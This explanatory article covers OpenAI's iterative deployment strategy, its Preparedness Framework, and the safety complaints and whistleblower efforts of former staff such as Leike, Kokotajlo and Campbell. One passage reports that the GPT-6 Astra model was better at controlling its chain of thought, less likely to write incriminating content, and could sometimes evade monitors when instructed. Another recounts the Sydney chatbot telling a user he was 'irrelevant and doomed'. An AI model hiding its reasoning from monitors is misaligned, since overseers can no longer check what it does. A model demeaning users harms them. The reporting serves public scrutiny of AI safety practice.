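# Former OpenAI staff on product pressure, safety and iterative deployment

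## What is iterative deployment, and why does OpenAI say it serves safety?

OpenAI says that iterative deployment, the practice of releasing its AI systems to the public one after another, makes them safer. Since 2024, several former staff have said that safety at the company comes second to products. Jan Leike said this when he resigned in May 2024. David Robinson, whose October 2026 departure was reported in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), criticised iterative deployment by name.

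Iterative deployment is OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching how people use and misuse it, and using what it learns to improve the safeguards for the next system. The company's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much of its safety research concerns alignment, or making an AI system act as its developers and users intend.

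The practice is older than ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared malicious uses. Sam Altman, the chief executive, now thinks the worry was misplaced, but he writes in *Our principles* (2026) that it led the company to discover iterative deployment, which he counts among the most important things OpenAI has figured out. In June 2020 the company opened its next model, GPT-3, to outside developers and researchers through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model running on OpenAI's computers. By the time it published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI was presenting such releases as a necessary part of making AI safe.

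### Iterative deployment and staged release

Iterative deployment is different from staged release, in which a developer gives one system to widening groups of users and checks the results between stages. The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 involved both. As part of the staged release, OpenAI gave the model's full hacking abilities only to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It told Fortune (2026) that it would widen access after watching how the model performed with them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the general version also went out in stages, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days.

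The iteration happens from one model to the next. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against cyberattacks with every launch since February 2026. For GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, it added detectors that look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity. For Astra, it also changed the training, then tested the model on a set of jailbreaks, which are requests written to trick a model past its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

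A company can widen access to a model in stages without applying what it learns to the next one, or it can release every model to everyone at once and still use what it learns from each to improve the next. OpenAI has not always distinguished between these two practices. In 2023 it described, in one sentence, releasing new systems to a "steadily broadening group of people" and continuously improving them from the lessons learned.

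### Three benefits

OpenAI makes its fullest case for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. The company claims that the approach helps it learn about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people use AI.

OpenAI argues that releasing a model teaches it things that testing cannot. Before release, it tests the model, asks outside experts to examine it and tries to prevent the harms it can foresee (it spent more than six months on this with GPT-4). But, as OpenAI put it in 2023, "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. So the company releases the model through its own services, where it can monitor use and act against abusers. It then builds defences against the misuse it has seen and adjusts its rules on what users may do. It also uses what it learns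 to guide research on safeguards for the next generation of models.

OpenAI gives examples of this working. After two years of offering GPT-3 and other models through its API, it reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that it could not have learned such things without real-world use. Answers that ChatGPT users flagged as wrong also became a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

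Much of this depends on OpenAI keeping the model on its own machines. If it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could run a copy that OpenAI couldn't monitor or withdraw.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives everyone outside the company time to adapt. Under this approach, people learn what a modestly powerful system does well and badly, workers and firms adjust, and legislators have an actual system to regulate. Then a somewhat stronger system arrives and the process repeats. The early rounds happen "while the stakes are relatively low", and society doesn't have to get everything right in one attempt. OpenAI doubted that anyone could work all this out in advance, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

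In 2026, Altman argued that society must contend with each successive level of AI capability, and that this takes time. He now treats iterative deployment as part of a larger aim he calls resilience. *Built for broad benefit*, which he wrote with Jakub Pachocki (2026), compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. As part of this adaptation, Altman wants defenders to use new models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, while the same models get better at attacking them.

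OpenAI wants to bring AI's benefits to people partly because that is its mission and partly because it sees wide access as safer. Altman and Pachocki hold that a future in which many people have capable AI is safer than one in which a few companies or governments control it, because more of the world can then help build the protections. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that wide access would decentralise power, improve research and bring in new ideas from more people.

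### Continuous and discontinuous progress

OpenAI's case for learning through deployment depends on how it expects AGI to arrive. OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump from AI that solves toy problems to AI that changes the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

If that is right, today's system differs only moderately from the one that will replace it. Its faults and criminal uses should resemble those of its successor, and OpenAI can find them now, when they do less damage. On this view, holding a model back has a safety drawback, because the company gives up information it will need later. OpenAI therefore claims that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

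On the discontinuous view, a jump separates today's systems from AGI, so experience with today's systems is a poor guide to AGI. A developer can practice for AGI by treating weak systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2, but Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, disputes that account.

Some people who expect AI to advance in jumps expect more than one. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that AI will not go instantly from being of little use to improving itself. But he expects what he calls phase changes, steps from one model to the next at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. He thinks there have been several already, and names GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 (an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering) among the plausible cases.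 The continuous view also allows for fast progress. In 2023 OpenAI expected even a transition that started slowly to go quickly in its final stages, and said that a slower one would be easier to make safe.

OpenAI uses the contrast to explain why people in the field disagreed so sharply about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It calls the release a "Rorschach test", after the inkblots in which different viewers see different things. Someone who expects continuous progress sees a large public trying out a fairly weak system, and the developer learning how it fails while failures still do little damage. Someone who expects a jump sees little to learn from the release, and may also see harm if it speeds up work on the system that matters. OpenAI doesn't spell out that harm, but thezvi says ChatGPT set off a huge increase in the use of language models and spending on them, and would have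 done so whether or not progress is continuous.

### The limits OpenAI sets

OpenAI's main check on what it releases is the Preparedness Framework, its published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. The company first issued the rules in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

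OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger. In cybersecurity, for example, it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and in the 2025 text it commits to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

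The procedure before a release goes roughly like this:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so as to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for deeper study first, including work by outside evaluators.
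3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
4. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The framework covers harms that OpenAI does not want to learn about by experience. Under it, the company tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy once under way. In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that past deployments mainly inform it about existing risks, and that new ones may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

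The 2025 revision loosened the rules in one respect. According to an April report in Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model above "medium risk". It can now release a High model with adequate safeguards. It may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

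Astra was the first model to test the upper threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed its training of new models and needed an approach beyond the current framework, because the risks of developing and testing models internally were also growing. On 1 September the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged its new safeguards sufficient, and it released the model broadly two days later.

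OpenAI said in 2025 that when a full release would be too risky, it could instead test a model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users or constrained environments, or release tools or technologies that the AI has developed rather than the AI itself. Altman told students in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024) that more advanced models would need more granular deployment. OpenAI also said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Altman writes that iterative deployment is not meant to be the company's only safety strategy, and he expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

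In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for the newest limit, which is on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They want AI developers to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

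OpenAI also qualifies the premise, warning in March 2025 that insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". One of its main safeguards, monitoring the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), has since become less dependable from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the new model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to.

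## What did the staff who left in 2024 say, and how well is it supported?

The best-known complaint came from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, also ran the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike explained his resignation in a thread on X on 17 May, and Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the roughly 25-person team.

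### Leike's thread

Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that they had "reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, was sometimes short of computing power, and was finding its research harder and harder to do. He also wrote that in recent years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted in part in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He added that OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about what AGI would mean.

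The claims about computing power and safety processes are easier to check than those about culture. Computing power appears in a budget, and whether a safety process ran properly before a given release is a question of fact. Claims about culture rest mostly on impressions, though Leike was well placed to form one.

His complaints concerned how the company divided its attention and resources, and he did not argue against gradual release as such. A person could make each of these complaints and still accept everything OpenAI says about learning from deployment. He asked his former colleagues to act with the gravity their work called for, and told them he believed they could "ship" the cultural change that was needed.

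Altman and Brockman replied on X, thanking Leike and writing that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, read the reply as a strategy of putting much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about how to make later ones safe. That is close to the reasoning behind iterative deployment, but the reply doesn't answer the complaint about computing power.

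### The promise of 20%

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute here means the use of GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but managers routinely turned the team down. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

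Five of the sources backed Leike's account and said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other members of the OpenAI nonprofit's board voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever, who had been the team's best advocate in budget disputes, never came back to work. Another source disagreed about the timing and said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the shortage began before Sutskever's vote and can't have been a punishment for it.

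It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise than whether the team lacked computing power. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI had not necessarily broken the promise when it closed the team after ten months, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

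OpenAI later gave the promise a wider meaning. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, it said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Altman repeated this on 1 August in a post that NDTV reproduced, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI's July 2023 statement partly supports this. In it, the company said it expected many teams to contribute and called the Superalignment team its chief research bet, though not necessarily the only recipient. But the stated purpose was to align superintelligence. "Safety efforts" can also include filtering a current product's output, so the later wording makes the promise much easier to keep.

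Leike wrote that his team was sometimes struggling for compute, a more modest claim than the headlines about a broken pledge. Several people confirmed his claim. In September 2024, William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, similarly told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

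None of this proves that products were the reason. OpenAI's leaders may have thought that testing real models was a better use of chips than research on a superintelligence nobody had built, in which case the dispute was between two kinds of safety work. That explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had protected its testing. GPT-4o, which it launched a few days before Leike resigned, was the first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, then five months old. According to a report in the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into a week despite complaints from employees. The staff expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. This episode fits Leike's remark about processes better than anything else on record from that spring, and it concerns the kind of testing that Altman and Brockman said they favoured.

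### What Kokotajlo said

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", spending more on guarding against risks and less on improving its models. He says that Altman claimed to agree, and that not much changed.

He resigned in April 2024, a month before Leike. In an email to his team, he wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He added, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," and said he was worried that the company was rushing forward regardless and rationalising its actions.

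In June, as an organiser of the "Right to Warn" open letter, he told the New York Times (in an article the NZ Herald also ran) that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI. He said the company had safety procedures, but they rarely seemed to slow anything down. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific complaint in the article was about a test of Microsoft's Bing in India, and that Microsoft denied it. This was a fair reading of the evidence available that month.

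OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

In the same article, Saunders, who had left in February, went further than Leike had. He said he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things to "see what happens and fix them afterward". He was describing iterative deployment, in unfriendly terms, more than two years before Robinson criticised it by name. Kokotajlo told TIME that "a sane civilization would not be proceeding" with AGI until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe. That objection applies to every company building AGI, however carefully it releases its products.

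In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. This figure has since been quoted more often than any other. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, describes the group as staff who focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. The group excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models, so the figure does not mean that half of the company's safety staff had left. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* blurred this distinction by reporting at one point that around half of the company's "safety researchers" had departed.

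Kokotajlo made the count himself, four months after leaving, but about 14 departures is plausible. Goldman names eight people, including the co-founder John Schulman, and Sutskever and Leike would make ten. When Fortune asked about the departures, OpenAI repeated a sentence it had given the New York Times in June about being proud of its record, and did not address the number.

Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had left, but he thought they were "individually giving up" and suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish. But he had friends who still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and some former members of the Superalignment team had moved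 to groups where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI created a safety and security committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board.

That same month Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote a letter about SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed the bill. The two wrote that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith", and that they had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". Goldman reports that the letter went to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, while The Decoder reports that it went to Governor Gavin Newsom.

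Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, as he described it, companies would study the long-term risks and make voluntary commitments about what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Those commitments would then serve as a template for laws. OpenAI made commitments of this kind when it published the Preparedness Framework, but he complained that it then resisted turning them into law.

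### Campbell's testimony and the Bing test

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She left after the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. She saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted. About half of her team also chose to leave. In May 2026 she testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission as a charity.

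OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined, she told the jury, and people often talked about AGI and safety. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization." The Piedmont Exedra, which covered that day of the trial, adds that she was concerned about the board after Altman's return, because its new members lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. (Its account also has OpenAI closing the Superalignment team at the end of 2024. Reports from the time put this in May.)

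She gave the same concrete example that Kokotajlo had given two years earlier. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 to users in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, was responsible for reviewing new models for major risks before release. By Microsoft's account, the two companies set up the board's review process in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability at which a model needed a review before its first release. So a procedure existed when Microsoft ran the test in 2022, although the companies might have disagreed over whether a small trial counted as a release.

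Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied the story in June 2024. He said the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a review. Campbell's sworn testimony contradicts him on the first point.

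There is also evidence of the test from the time. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found that they resembled those that a New York Times journalist and others got from the new Bing three months later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. The forum post supports the claim that Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India and that it behaved badly, but it can't establish which model the chatbot used.

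If Kokotajlo and Campbell are right, the episode fits poorly with OpenAI's account of how it learns from use. A small test revealed a fault, as such tests are meant to, but similar behaviour remained when many more people got access. Much of the blame would fall on Microsoft, which ran the test. OpenAI's share would depend on what the joint board did once it knew, and Kokotajlo is the only source for that.

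Campbell said that the model posed no huge risk, and that what mattered was to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under cross-examination, she conceded that building AGI probably required a lot of money, but said that building a superintelligent system without the right safeguards would not fit the mission she had signed up for. The Piedmont Exedra reports a smaller concession. In its account, she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said that the mission did not necessarily need it.

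She also said she had signed the November 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Altman told the court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He rejected testimony that he was dishonest.

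The case ended without a ruling on any of this. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported. Had the case gone on, the jury would have considered whether the founders misappropriated Musk's donations and broke their word to him to pursue a commercial path, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Neither a win nor a loss for OpenAI would therefore have settled whether Campbell was right about safety.

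The same caution applies to a more serious allegation from the trial. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert on nonprofit law testified that no board should accept such conduct, but he was only assuming that it had happened.

### Weighing the witnesses

Leike had direct knowledge of his team's computing power because he co-led the team. Saunders had direct knowledge of a security problem, and told the Senate that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Campbell knew firsthand about the closure of her own team, and Kokotajlo about his conversation with Altman. Kokotajlo said he could not see what went on behind the scenes after the board crisis, and his account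 of Bing was secondhand. That account agrees with Campbell's, but the agreement is weaker evidence if both heard the story from the same colleagues.

Former employees who speak out are also not a fair sample. Content employees tend to stay, and those who do leave have little reason to post about it. Sutskever left in the same week as Leike and expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". This is a weak counterweight to Leike's thread, because a polite farewell is poor evidence that someone had no complaints. Two years later, Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. The memo was more about Altman's honesty than about products, and Sutskever later supported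 his return to keep the company from being destroyed.

Staff also had financial reasons to stay silent. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away departing staff's equity if they criticised the company, and Kokotajlo was prepared to give up about $1.7 million by refusing to sign. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity. These pressures are a reason to think that more people shared the complaints than said so, but the anonymity means outsiders can't judge how well placed each source was.

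Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and presents itself as the more careful of the two. Leike's new job is little reason to discount the claims about compute in his thread, because other people confirmed them. It is more reason to discount his broad judgement about culture, which can't be checked against a budget.

People's beliefs about the future probably affect how they judge OpenAI's safety work more than who employs them. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and the chance that AGI would arrive by 2027 at 50%. Someone who expects this will think almost any company building AGI is reckless. Critics such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought AGI was decades away and the danger overhyped, so the same week of GPT-4o tests might not have alarmed them much. Their timeline looks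 less plausible now that OpenAI has launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

Campbell's testimony is weakened by the fact that Musk's lawyers chose her. Musk owns a rival AI developer, xAI, and OpenAI called his lawsuit an attempt to undercut its growth and help xAI. His lawyers had no reason to call former employees who thought OpenAI had handled safety well. But several of her answers didn't help Musk, including that the Bing test posed little risk and that OpenAI's approach was better than xAI's. She also testified under oath and answered questions from the other side's lawyers, unlike Kahn's anonymous sources.

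## Why did former staff ask for a right to warn, and can insiders speak now?

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise it. On 17 May, the day of Leike's thread, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms of the company's exit agreement. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI, and even mentioning that the agreement existed was a breach. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quotes, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

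Kokotajlo did not sign. According to a statement reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, the paperwork and OpenAI's messages made clear to him that he would lose his equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak later mattered more, and he told the company that he thought the policy was unethical. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* puts it at 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after the story reached the press, so he kept his equity.

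Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post on X in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Piper then found his signature on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI never used the clause, but the threat of losing equity could still deter former employees from speaking.

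SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that within days OpenAI said it would not enforce the clause. OpenAI also promised to release former staff from one-sided agreements. *OpenAI Fallout* raised the worry that only some of them had received the release email, since anyone who hadn't still couldn't say so. This seems to have been mostly wrong. All of the roughly half a dozen former employees Piper had been in touch with before the release later told her they were free. Among people who signed after 2019, the exceptions she knew of had mutual agreements, as Sutskever did.

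Some of the emails told people that OpenAI was releasing them from the agreement, but others said only that the company "does not intend to enforce" it, which is weaker. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, was released but at first kept quiet about it because he thought he still couldn't reveal that the agreement had existed. He asked the company for permission to mention it, and the company agreed.

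Former staff could sell their equity only in sales the company arranged, so OpenAI also kept some control over when they could turn it into cash. CNBC reported that in at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. OpenAI said it did not expect to change its policy of giving everyone the same offers, but that is not a firm commitment.

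In July 2024, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements were illegal because they could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it had removed the non-disparagement terms and that its whistleblower policy protected the right to go to the authorities.

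Removing those terms did not free people to say everything they knew. Beth Barnes signed the agreement when she left OpenAI, and later founded METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She said that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. In her view, ordinary confidentiality agreements do more to suppress criticism, because they cover anything a person saw inside the company. She also said that a company that dislikes what a former employee says can become less willing to collaborate, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

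### The letter of June 2024

Thirteen people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and two were current or former Google DeepMind staff. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

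Signing the letter did not necessarily mean accusing an employer. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at DeepMind, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. He thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn the public's trust, and that a right to warn was a first step. Zvi also pointed out that the signers were a small share of everyone who had worked at OpenAI.

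The signers argued that AI companies know things others don't about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work, and how likely different kinds of harm are. The companies had only weak duties to share this with governments, and none to share it with the public. They also had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the signers did not believe that special forms of corporate governance could change that. Without an effective regulator, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking to anyone except the company, and whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signers weren't yet regulated.

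They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with a critic's equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
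4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signers want staff to remain free to go to the public as long as no adequate anonymous process exists. Once one does, they accept that staff should use it first. They also agree that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

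OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These only partly met the second principle, because the signers had also asked for a route to regulators and independent experts. The hotline and the committee both belonged to OpenAI, and Altman sat on the committee at the time.

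Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the fourth principle. He agreed that whistleblower protections were necessary, but wrote that disclosing a leading lab's confidential information "can be outright dangerous", however good the motive. He thought the signers wanted to let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit, and that a right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough. He also feared that safety staff would lose the trust they depended on. Lab leaders had long let employees talk publicly about AI catastrophe, provided they kept the company's secrets. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might stop a launch.

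Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered the last point from experience. She said colleagues brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might cause a delay, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Two signers, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, said the aim was to get companies to build a process that people would actually use.

I think Achiam's description was too broad, given the condition, but he had found a real gap.

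The letter doesn't specify who decides that a process is inadequate or has failed, so in practice the employee would decide. Zvi, who supported the first three principles, also thought the fourth went too far. He preferred that people break the rules only when things are bad enough, and then accept the consequences.

### What the public can learn from a release

The letter doesn't oppose gradual release. But OpenAI defends the practice partly by arguing that it gives society time to adapt, and people can adapt only to what they know about. After a launch, users soon learn where a model makes mistakes, but not what the earlier tests showed, whether the testers had enough time, or how many other users are being harmed.

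Jacob Hilton, another signer, used the Preparedness Framework as his example. He called it well drafted and thorough, but said the public had no good way to tell whether OpenAI was following it. A team that got too little time for its tests might be able to complain only to the company. Outsiders heard about GPT-4o's rushed tests only after the model was in use. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

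Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, called on the company in the New York Times in October 2025 to publish evidence for its safety claims. Altman had just said that OpenAI had mitigated serious mental-health problems among ChatGPT users and could relax its restrictions, including by allowing erotica for adults. If Altman was right, iterative deployment had worked as intended, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this without figures from before and after the fix.

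The problem may extend to research on jobs and the economy. Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks* summarises a WIRED report that at least two researchers had left because they thought OpenAI was too reluctant to publish unflattering work. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, dismissed the claims in an internal memo. If Cunningham was right, workers and firms were adjusting to AI without some of the research they most needed.

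### What the law protects

The signers asked companies for promises because the law gave them little protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI employees whistleblower protection. But according to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Someone worried about rushed tests might struggle to show a risk on that scale.

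SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking California law, rather than just a promise as when Hilton wrote, and an employee could then report the conduct as illegal.

There is still no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's page on the bill. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody has broken a law, which is the protection the signers had said was missing. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement, double back pay and damages in federal court. *What the AI Whistleblower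 Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, adds that employees could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

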